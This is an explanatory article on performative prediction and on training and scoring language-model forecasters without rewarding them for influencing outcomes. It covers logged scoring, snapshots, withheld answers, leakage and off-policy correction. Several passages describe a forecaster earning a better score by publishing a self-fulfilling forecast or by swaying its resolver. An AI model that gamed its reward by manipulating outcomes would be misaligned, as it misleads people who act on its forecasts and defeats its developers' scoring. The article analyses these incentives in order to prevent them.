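# Scoring predictions against outcomes the model cannot affect: logged records, frozen snapshots and withheld answers

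## How an answer can change its own score, and three ways to prevent it

A prediction is performative when it changes the event it describes. A navigation app that names the fastest road out of a stadium can fill that road with cars until it is no longer the fastest. A respected analyst who forecasts a company's bankruptcy can cause it by scaring off investors. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", carries out an act instead of describing one. Machine-learning researchers adopted the term in 2020 (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

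A prediction's effect on its own outcome matters most when someone scores the prediction. Developers train and test forecasting models by comparing answers with what happened, so a model rewarded for being right gets the same reward if its answer causes the outcome it predicted. Developers can prevent this in three ways. They can score answers against outcomes recorded before the model answered, run the model inside a stored copy of its environment that does not react to it, or let events continue in the real world while withholding the answer from everyone who might act on it. Each method sacrifices some accuracy or realism, or takes longer to produce a score.

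### From input to score

An episode is one round of training or testing. The model receives an input, X, such as a question, a patient's record or a view of the road, and gives an answer. At some point an outcome, Y, occurs and somebody records it. A score then compares the answer with the outcome. The rule that turns inputs into answers is called the policy, and in most of what follows it is a trained model.

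*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws such systems as graphs in which an arrow means that one thing causally affects another. In ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, arrows lead from the answer and from the label to the reward, but no arrow joins the answer to the label. A photograph of a cat, for example, keeps its label whatever the model answers. The paper contrasts this with an online system that predicts share prices and receives its labels only after people have traded on its predictions. This adds an arrow from the answer to the state of the world. If enough people trust the system, a forecast that a share will be worth nothing in a week can push the company into bankruptcy, and the system then receives full reward for an accurate forecast.

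This argument doesn't assume that the model wants anything. Everitt and colleagues treat the reward as a useful fiction, because a model whose parameters no longer change receives no reward but still behaves as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. Incentives in training therefore help predict how the model will behave in use.

A forecast's effect on its outcome can also make the forecast wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, after which cases fall. In the paper's simplified version, the government acts whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and its action always works. No forecast can then be correct, because many cases occur only if the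 forecast gives them a probability of one half or less.

### Proper scoring rules, and what they assume

Forecasters usually work under a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. If every other report has a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. The most common example for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

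Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and publishing a forecast of 90% would raise that chance to 90%, while publishing a forecast of 50% would leave it unchanged. The 50% forecast misses by 0.5 whether or not the event happens, so its expected Brier score is 0.25. The manipulative 90% forecast gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If the chance stays at 50% whatever the model answers, the 90% forecast's expected score is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, which is worse than the honest forecast's 0.25.

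| Forecast | Expected Brier score if the forecast moves the event | Expected Brier score if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.41 |

For a forecast f and a true chance p, the expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is the event's uncertainty, which is greatest at even odds. A forecaster who cannot affect p can lower only the first term, which is zero when f = p. But when the forecast changes p, the forecaster can also lower the second term by pushing p toward 0 or 1. In the example, the event does happen 90% of the time once people have read the manipulative forecast, so the forecast has no error, and comparing forecasts with frequencies would not reveal the manipulation.

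The theory of scoring rules assumed that this case does not arise. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of that assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who supposed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses what happens without the assumption. In one of the paper's models, publishing a forecast f moves the chance of the event from p to αf + (1 − α)p, where α runs from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the forecast fulfils itself completely, as in the example above). For any strictly proper rule, any α above zero and any uncertain event except one at even odds, the honest forecast, f = p, is not even a local optimum. With α = 0.25 and a true chance of 70%, for example, the honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while the best available forecast, 80%,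 scores 0.205. Publishing that forecast raises the real chance only to 72.5%, so it influences the event and is still wrong.

At even odds, by contrast, an honest 50% scores best under the same formula as long as the chance moves less than halfway towards the forecast. If it moves more than halfway, 50% scores worst. Chan also tried adding audits, with an expected penalty that grows with the gap between the forecast and the honest one. Heavier penalties narrow the gap, but under a strictly proper scoring rule no finite penalty closes it. Chan concedes that it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The auditor would also need to know something about the true chance already.

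The best-scoring forecast can be a very bad one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's chosen response curve, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. Depositors would presumably prefer the 10% forecast. The 10% and 90% forecasts tie with an expected Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), but a forecast of 100% produces a run 94.6% of the time and has a better expected score of 0.054.

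Oesterheld and colleagues looked for a scoring rule that would fix this problem. For yes-or-no questions, they found rules that keep the error as small as one likes, provided that someone can put a bound on how strongly forecasts affect events. These rules must weight accuracy at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, which makes them impractical for people and probably for training too. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can push the error below a certain floor. In their analysis, the forecaster does report honestly when the distribution of outcomes stays fixed while it chooses a report. A developer can arrange this by changing the episode without changing the score.

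### One condition and three designs

The condition that all three designs aim at is

P(Y | X, answer) = P(Y | X).

Learning the answer should not change the odds of the outcome for someone who already knows the input. This has to hold for every answer the model could have given, not only the one it gave. Otherwise, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input would pass trivially, even if each of its answers moved the market. Boeken and colleagues make this explicit by treating the forecast as something set from outside, and they call a target forecast-invariant if no setting of the forecast changes it.

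The input must also be fixed before the model answers. A forecast may be conditional on a government's policy, for example, and the government may choose that policy after reading the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail again in this situation, even if the forecast doesn't change the odds under any given policy, because it still influences which policy's odds apply.

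*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes the incentive to influence the world from the ability to do so. The incentive exists when a path of arrows leads from the state of the world to the reward, and the ability requires a path from the answer to the state. Scoring predictions against outcomes requires the path from the state to the reward, so the designs cut the path from the answer to the state.

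Logged scoring uses questions that have already closed, so the model's answer cannot alter the outcome. The developer withholds the result and scores the answer against the archive. Closed questions also give immediate feedback, while a forecaster tested on open questions may wait months or years for a result, as El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*.

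A frozen snapshot suits models that act before they finish answering. A model that searches the web or steers a car interacts with its environment many times in one episode, and each interaction can affect what comes next. The snapshot is a stored copy of that environment, such as a set of web pages or a recording of traffic, and it only replays what was stored, whatever the model does. The pages stay the same however often the model opens them, and the other cars keep to their recorded paths. The outcome may be part of the recording or come from a separate log, in which case the developer combines the snapshot with logged scoring.

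In a withheld rollout, the model answers a question about the live world whose outcome nobody knows yet, and the developer locks the answer away until someone has recorded the outcome. If even one employee trades on the forecast, or one program reads the file and adjusts a price, the answer can affect the outcome again. So no person or machine that affects the outcome may see the answer before the outcome is recorded. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes a version of this method, the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only in episodes where nobody reads its answer.

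With these designs, people can still read the model's answers once it is in use, and those answers will still influence events. The designs ensure only that training never rewarded the model for that influence. Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on independent labels to keep acting as if its answers had no effect on the labels, whether or not they do.

### What one recorded outcome can score

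Once an election result is known, a developer can compute the Brier score of any probability forecast of it, including forecasts that nobody made at the time. This is full feedback, meaning that one recorded outcome is enough to score every possible answer.

Advertising is the standard counterexample. A website shows a visitor one advertisement and records whether the visitor clicks. Beygelzimer and Langford (2008) observe in *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* that nobody learns whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different one. They call this partial feedback because the record shows only what followed the action taken. Medical treatment has the same structure, since a doctor sees how the patient fared on the prescribed drug but not how the patient would have fared on the alternative. Textbooks, including Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019),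 more often use the name bandit feedback, after the slot machine. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats bandit feedback as a special case of partial feedback.

Whether a fixed record can score an answer depends more on what the answer does than on its subject. A click log can score any forecast of whether a visitor will click on the advertisement that the site showed. The log is not enough when the answer is itself a choice of advertisement, because the developer wants to measure how the new choice influences the visitor, and a record that the choice cannot affect does not contain that influence.

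Developers who use such records anyway face off-policy bias, the error from judging one policy on data gathered under another. Suppose an old system showed umbrellas only on rainy days. The click rate in its log is a rainy-day rate, so it overestimates how often people would click if a new system showed umbrellas in sunshine. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this kind of bias by giving more weight to choices the old system rarely made, but no weighting can estimate the results of choices missing from the log, such as showing umbrellas in sunshine.

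With partial feedback, each usable score also takes more questions, time, money or forgone benefit. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) reports the standard result for systems that run their own experiments. With K options and T rounds, the smallest achievable total shortfall against the best single option grows in proportion to √(KT). A site with twice as many advertisements to choose from therefore needs about twice as many rounds to reach the same average shortfall.

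Withheld rollouts are hard to collect for another reason, even with full feedback. Each score takes as long as the event does, and nobody benefits from the answer while it is withheld. Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar distinction between samples from a simulation, which are easy to get, and samples from real deployment, which are hard to get. One of their examples is a bank that may wait several years to see which borrowers default.

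### When the answer finally gets out

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a developer scores a model and those in which people use it. Some of it comes from the age of the data, since a log from 2021 reflects the prices, habits and news of that year. The rest comes from scoring the model on outcomes it cannot affect, because people who could not react to its answers during scoring can react to them afterwards.

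Some school districts in the United States predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low chances, an example Kehrenberg and colleagues take from earlier work by Kim and Perdomo. The help doesn't change the student's past grades or living situation, which the model uses as input, but it raises the chance of graduating given those facts. A model trained on data from years without such help will therefore underestimate the chances of the students who get it.

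Whether that counts as an error depends on how the school uses the prediction. The pessimistic number is right for deciding who needs help, because the school wants to know what would happen without it. But to plan how many graduates to expect, the school needs a forecast that accounts for the help, and scoring the model only on students who received none will not produce one.

### The outcome that reaches the answer

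In leakage, the reverse of manipulation, the outcome or information about it reaches the model before the model answers. Logged scoring and snapshots are most at risk, because in both the outcome may already exist somewhere the model can reach. Developers try to prevent leakage by excluding information from after a cutoff date from a backdated test. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes two ways such information can still reach a language model. The model may have read about the event in training, or it may retrieve a document written or edited after the cutoff.

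Ordinary web search leaves the second route open, even with a date filter. El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched for evidence with Google's date filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. When they gave a language model pages from these searches for 93 questions from 2025, its mean Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly or completely. Manipulation produced a similar improvement in the 50% example, from 0.25 to 0.09. A reader therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a result near 0.1 came from skill, a leak or a forecast that influenced the event.

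Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters in practice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system that uses search, estimates that about 1.65% of its search results reveal later events, and concludes that the effect on its scores is immaterial even assuming the system had no skill on the affected questions. The two rates are closer than they look, because this one counts search results and the other counts questions. At about a hundred pages per question, as in the Google audit, a rate of 1.65% would affect roughly four questions in five if leaks were spread at random, though they probably cluster. The studies differ more in how they tested for harm. El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which some page revealed the answer and, in the leaky condition, supplied the leaky pages without the clean ones around them, so their 0.108 is closer to a worst case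 than to the damage in an average search.

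## Language-model forecasters trained on questions already resolved

A language model learns from text that runs up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. If a country votes three months after that date, the developer can look up the result, but the model's training text doesn't contain it. Since 2025, several groups have used this gap to train forecasters by logged scoring.

### One training episode, step by step

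The developer first collects questions that closed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Many come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a probability. For each question, the developer sets a cutoff date and puts the question and news from before that date into the model's prompt. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability.

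Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different reasoning and a different probability each time. The developer samples several forecasts of the same question, usually four or eight, and scores each one against the recorded outcome. An update then makes the reasoning behind the better-than-average forecasts more likely and the rest less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in its work on mathematics problems. Comparing forecasts within a group removes some of the effect of luck, because a surprising outcome lowers the scores of the whole group and the update depends only on the differences between scores.

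The number that decides how strongly the update favours a forecast is its advantage. In the original version of GRPO this is

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the forecast's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Dividing by σ causes trouble when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, the model has sampled forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better.

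| Forecast | r − μ if the event happens | r − μ if it does not | Average of r − μ | Average of (r − μ) / σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 | −0.94 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 | −0.11 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.015 | +0.42 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 | +0.64 |

Dividing by the spread of the rewards moves the highest average advantage from the honest 80% forecast to the 90% forecast. The rewards are about three times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

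Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. When they trained their model with the original formula and no other safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so they added penalties for such text.

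### What the training runs achieved

Turtel and colleagues took a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. For each market question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and gave the model headlines from before that date. They tested on 1,265 Polymarket questions, with every forecast dated after the last training question had resolved.

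The untrained model had a mean Brier score of 0.215 on the test questions (lower is better), and the best trained version scored 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and market prices at the same moments scored 0.151. Training therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap to the market. The best version combined seven forecasts per question and was trained with ReMax, a relative of GRPO that compares each forecast with a learned baseline. GRPO without the division scored 0.192.

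Some of the same researchers got a larger gain from fewer questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions. They rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome, which is also a strictly proper score. On 293 Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A Qwen3 model seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training. The median of seven forecasts from Qwen3-32B before the training scored 0.239, so combining forecasts does not explain the gain.

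*Future-as-Label* also withholds the forecasts from the resolver, a second language model that reads later news and decides whether each event happened. If the resolver could read the forecasts, a persuasive one could sway the recorded outcome, and the forecaster could again gain by changing what the developer scores it on. With the forecasts withheld, the resolver's mistakes add noise that the forecaster cannot exploit.

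Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes a run with a larger model. Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions and tested it on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. On the tournament's baseline score, answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Answering 18.8% to every question, the rate at which the previous tournament's questions had resolved "yes", would have earned 22.3.

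Mantic's training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, so some are later than the test. The model may have learned things from their outcomes that no forecaster could have known in the spring of 2025. Turtel and colleagues ruled this out in 2025 by starting their test after the last training outcome.

All of these runs used yes-or-no questions, which a model has a good chance of answering correctly even with poor reasoning. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model mostly on questions that ask for a name or a place, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Language models wrote the 52,183 questions in their dataset, OpenForesight, from about 248,000 news articles. The forecaster gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it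 is wrong.

This score rewards honest probabilities but gives little reward for guessing. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average if the model reports q = 0.1, and any answer with q = 0 scores 0. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" in about 40% of cases. Chandak and colleagues added a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, which raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Because the bonus does not depend on q, reporting an honest probability still gives the highest average reward. On 302 later questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat gpt-oss-120b on the probability score, although several larger models gave the right answer more often.

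### What a recorded outcome can and cannot score

Developers can score any final forecast the model produces during training against the known outcome, so they don't need to reuse forecasts from an older system. This leaves little off-policy bias, though the software can still introduce some. Mantic notes that the program that generates forecasts and the program that updates the model can assign different probabilities to the same text, and reweights the samples to correct for this.

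With full feedback, a simple enough forecaster would not need reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training that includes GRPO. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that, for models that output probabilities directly, one common reward for calibrated answers moves the model, on average, in the same direction as ordinary training on the Brier score. It recommends reinforcement learning when feedback is partial. Developers still use reinforcement learning for language-model forecasters because these models write out their reasoning before giving a probability, and developers have no labels for the reasoning, only a score for the final probability.

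Off-policy bias reappears in the steps before the forecast. Mantic had research agents investigate each question before training began, and stored their findings as a fixed prompt. The forecaster can learn to reason better about those findings, but it can't learn to look for better ones, because the prompt contains no record of what a different search would have found. The research does matter, since the model gained 7 points from training with the stored research and Mantic's forecasting tools, compared with 3 without them.

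Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) added search to the training loop in *Do Your Own Research*, a step Mantic had left for later work. Their model searches the web, reads pages and consults financial data during each training episode, with filters meant to exclude anything published after the question's cutoff date. Over training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast, and its calibration improved by 30–40%. The paper ranks the model ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, with Brier scores of 0.254 and 0.256 on 265 questions, but that difference is too small to mean much, and always answering 50% would score slightly better, at 0.25. The drop in search attempts is therefore better evidence than the ranking that training affected how the model searches. Live search also reintroduces leaks that date filters miss. *Agentic Forecasting with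 Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) still found later information in 1.5% of search results after four layers of filtering.

Turning forecasts into bets also assumes that the bets would not have changed the market price. Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every test question, on whichever side their model considered underpriced, and added a cent per share for fees and price movement. The bets cost $433 in total and made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all of the profit came from questions on which the market price was between 40% and 60%. The archive holds both the price and the outcome, so a bet on either side can be scored. Buying one share would hardly move the price, but an order for thousands could use up the cheapest offers and push the price towards the model's own estimate, and the archive cannot show how far. Turtel and colleagues warn against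 reading the simulation as an estimate of real financial trading.

### Noisy outcomes and the cost of a score

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. The correct probability that a die will land on six is one in six, yet after any single roll a forecast of either 0% or 100% would have scored better. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how much this noise slows learning, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model's reward depended on the correct answer. In another, Levy treated the correct answer as the percentage chance of a "yes", drew a random yes or no with that chance, and based the reward on the draw. He ran the noisy version twice with different draws. One run came close to the noise-free version, and the other came close to a control that learned only the answer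 format.

To address this, Levy replaced outcomes with market prices as the target, using 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. A price gives a steadier signal than a single yes or no, but training a model to reproduce prices does not push it to outperform the market. That limit may be acceptable for now, since the market was still well ahead of every model in the 2025 test.

The other way to deal with noise is to use more questions, and logged scoring makes them cheap. Chandak and colleagues spent about $2,200 writing their training questions, and their final run took about 1,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 runs each took about three days on eight H100s.

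Usable questions are limited because they have to fall between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present, and each new model with a later cutoff makes some of the old ones useless. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding questions about older events that the model recalls poorly and about invented events.

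### When the model remembers the outcome

A model can earn reward by recalling an outcome if its training text reported it. Developers guard against this by using only questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but published cutoffs are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Biden had met Xi that year. It replied that it knew of no such meeting. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, November 15. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, after which its stored knowledge cannot grow.

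The problem affects some of the results above. Qwen3 models have no official knowledge cutoff, and Chandak and colleagues got inconsistent dates when they asked the models for one, most often October 2023 or June 2024. They therefore tested only on events from May 2025 onwards, after the models' release in April. *Future-as-Label* also uses Qwen3 and states that all its training events came after the knowledge cutoff, but its training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025 and its test forecasts begin in February 2025, so memory could have helped with some questions in either set. Before the forecasting training, the model had the same memory and scored much worse, so memory alone cannot explain the improvement, though the training may have taught the model to use it.

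*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites 2026 work reporting that telling a model to ignore what it knows is not enough to keep later information out of its forecasts. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured this leakage. They split each model's written reasoning into separate claims, estimated how much each claim moved the forecast, and checked when it first became public. When models were only instructed to respect the date, later information made up 5.2% of the weight behind forecasts by Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, where memory could not help, the figures were between 0.2% and 0.6%. Having each model review its own claims reduced leakage in all three, with the largest drop in Qwen, to 1.6%. The method covers only written reasoning, so it would miss a memory that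 changes the forecast without appearing there.

A small amount of leaked information can change a score a great deal. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome. The error shrinks by the same fraction, and because the Brier score squares the error, the score falls by a fraction w(2 − w). For example, a leak-free forecast of 40% for an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09. That reduction is three-quarters of what perfect recall of the outcome would produce.

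To check their estimates against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), including invented news stories about 988 forecasting questions. The training data was the same except that the stories gave the real outcomes for only one copy. That copy's Brier score was better by about 0.01 on questions with one such story and by 0.063 on questions with 64. Training improved the Brier score by 0.025 in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 run and by 0.068 in *Future-as-Label*. Heavy leakage could therefore produce gains about as large as those researchers attribute to training.

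The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061, although they could not have remembered any of the outcomes. A model's training legitimately gives it more information about the period just after the cutoff than about later months, and this produces the same pattern as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish this effect from leakage.

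Zhang and Stadie propose adding a reference from outside the test. The evaluator can look for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops abruptly. Alternatively, the evaluator can compare the model with one that has similar knowledge of recent events but cannot have seen the outcomes. If that comparison gives an estimate for the whole test, the evaluator adds the estimate to the measured Brier score.

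A comparison of GPT-5.5 with related models' live forecasts showed a drop of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. In the experiment with the two copies, the same kind of estimate was about twice the true effect, so the drop is better evidence that a leak exists than of its size. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in the other models, but their tests could have missed effects of 0.05 or more.

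*Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) looks instead at which answer a model picks. A model that picks the outcome the market favoured at the time is probably reasoning from what people knew then. If it repeatedly picks outcomes that the market thought unlikely but that did happen, it is probably remembering them. The method can't identify a leak on any single question, because a good forecaster also sometimes beats the market.

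Training on resolved questions also teaches the model new outcomes. A model that has learned who won an election can use that knowledge on a question about the primaries later in training. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed their model each question once, in date order, and reported severe overfitting when they repeated questions. Chandak and colleagues made five passes through their data and found no notable difference between date order and random order. Their questions were more varied and each came from a different article, which may explain the disagreement, but neither group tested this.

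Paleka and colleagues point out that training on questions in date order also has a drawback, because the model gets little practice at forecasting further ahead. Once it has learned what happened up to March, a question about April is a one-month forecast, even if the news it is given stops in January.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

A question's presence in the dataset can also reveal its answer. Suppose a developer in January 2024 collects questions that have already resolved, and one of them asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be yes, because the question could not resolve to "no" until 2036. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues were trivial to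 answer for the same reason.

The remedy is to keep only questions whose answers would be known, whichever way they resolved, by the time the developer builds the dataset. Turtel and colleagues did this for their 2025 test set, keeping only questions that had been due to close by then, which protects the reported score. They did not do it for the training questions, so the model may have learned that questions with distant deadlines tend to resolve "yes". That would mislead it on questions that are still open.

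Questions written after the event bring further problems, because news reports cover what happened far more than what didn't and contain details that nobody would have asked about beforehand. A dataset by Dai and colleagues, for example, includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues showed that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. Adding altered versions of the questions with the opposite answer helps only partly, because they are just as oddly specific.

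Chandak and colleagues wrote their questions from the articles that reported the answers, and more than 40% of the questions that passed their first checks contained the answer word for word. A second language model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest. Training a model on 30,000 of the original, unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. In a test set, the same leak would have inflated the model's score.

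They also withheld all news from the month before each question resolved, in case an article had the wrong date or reported the result early. This reduces the risk of leaking answers into training but makes training less realistic, because a deployed forecaster can read yesterday's news.

*Future-as-Label* avoids some of this hindsight by generating each question only from articles published before its cutoff date. Hindsight can still enter when the resolver discards questions it can't settle with confidence. Often no article reports that an event didn't happen, and if the resolver discards questions about such events more often than others, the remaining questions will resolve "yes" too often.

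### When people start reading the forecasts

None of these leaks lets the forecaster change the outcome, but its forecasts can change some outcomes once people read them. One of Turtel and colleagues' test questions asked whether the highest temperature in London on a certain day would fall between 37 and 38°F, which no forecast could affect. Chandak and colleagues give the example of predicting which company the US government will buy a stake in. If investors trust the forecaster, its answer could raise that company's share price, making the purchase more expensive and perhaps less likely.

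The archive contains reactions to forecasts, because voters read polls and traders watched market prices as events unfolded. A model can learn from this how people respond to predictions in general, but not how they will respond to its own, which didn't exist at the time. A forecaster with millions of users might have more influence than any source in its training data.

Researchers have so far said little about what happens when people act on these models' forecasts. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges of deployment. *Future-as-Label* reports that its developers are exploring feedback loops in deployment but did not evaluate them. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that nobody has tested the OpenForesight model with real money or against expert forecasters in a tournament. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions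 and scores each forecast after the event, which removes the gap between old questions and new ones, but it also leaves open how acting on the forecasts affects outcomes.

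## Advertising and recommendation: learning from logged clicks

A news site that wants to choose better stories for its front page may have records of millions of past visits, including whether each visitor clicked. The log only covers responses to the stories visitors were shown, so the site has to estimate how they would have responded to others.

### Why raw averages mislead

An item's average click rate in the log can have off-policy bias, as it did for the umbrellas that the old system showed only on rainy days. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the problem with records of two treatments for kidney stones.

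| | Open surgery | Less invasive procedure |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |

The less invasive procedure has the higher success rate overall, but surgery has the higher rate for both small and large stones. Doctors had mostly used surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat. To find out what the success rate would be if every patient had surgery, a hospital has to apply surgery's two success rates to the mix of all 700 patients, 51% of whom had small stones. That gives 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% = 83%. The same calculation gives 78% for the less invasive procedure, so the ranking reverses.

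This correction is enough only if nothing besides stone size influenced both the doctors' choices and the results. If doctors also kept frail patients away from surgery, for example, the new figures would still be wrong. Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in advertising data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Overall, people clicked on the second ad on a page more often when the system predicted that the top ad would do well. When the researchers split the pages by how well the system predicted the second ad would do, the relationship reversed. They could not rule out that another, unknown factor would reverse it again.

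Randomisation removes this doubt. If the old policy chooses displays partly at random and records the probabilities, the developer knows exactly how each one was selected.

### Dividing by the old policy's probabilities

Inverse propensity scoring uses those recorded probabilities. Let x be what the site knows about a visit, a the item it displayed, and r the reward, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The propensity p(a | x) is the probability that the old policy displays a on such a visit. For a new policy π, which would display π(x), the estimated click rate over n visits is

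V = (1/n) × Σ r × 1[a = π(x)] / p(a | x).

The term 1[a = π(x)] equals 1 if the old policy displayed what the new one would have displayed, and 0 otherwise. Visits on which the policies differ therefore add nothing to the sum, and clicks on the remaining visits count for more when the old policy was unlikely to show that item.

This works because the propensity cancels. On a single visit, the old policy displays the new policy's choice with probability p (the propensity), and the visitor then clicks with probability c. As long as p is not zero, the visit's expected contribution is p × c / p = c, the click rate the new policy would have had on that visit. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) trace the method to a 1952 paper on sampling by Horvitz and Thompson.

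Suppose a site chooses between two ads at random, showing ad B 10% of the time, and B's click rate is 8%. A log of 10,000 displays will contain about 1,000 of B, with about 80 clicks. Each of those clicks counts as 1/0.1 = 10, so the estimated click rate for always showing B is 80 × 10 / 10,000 = 8%.

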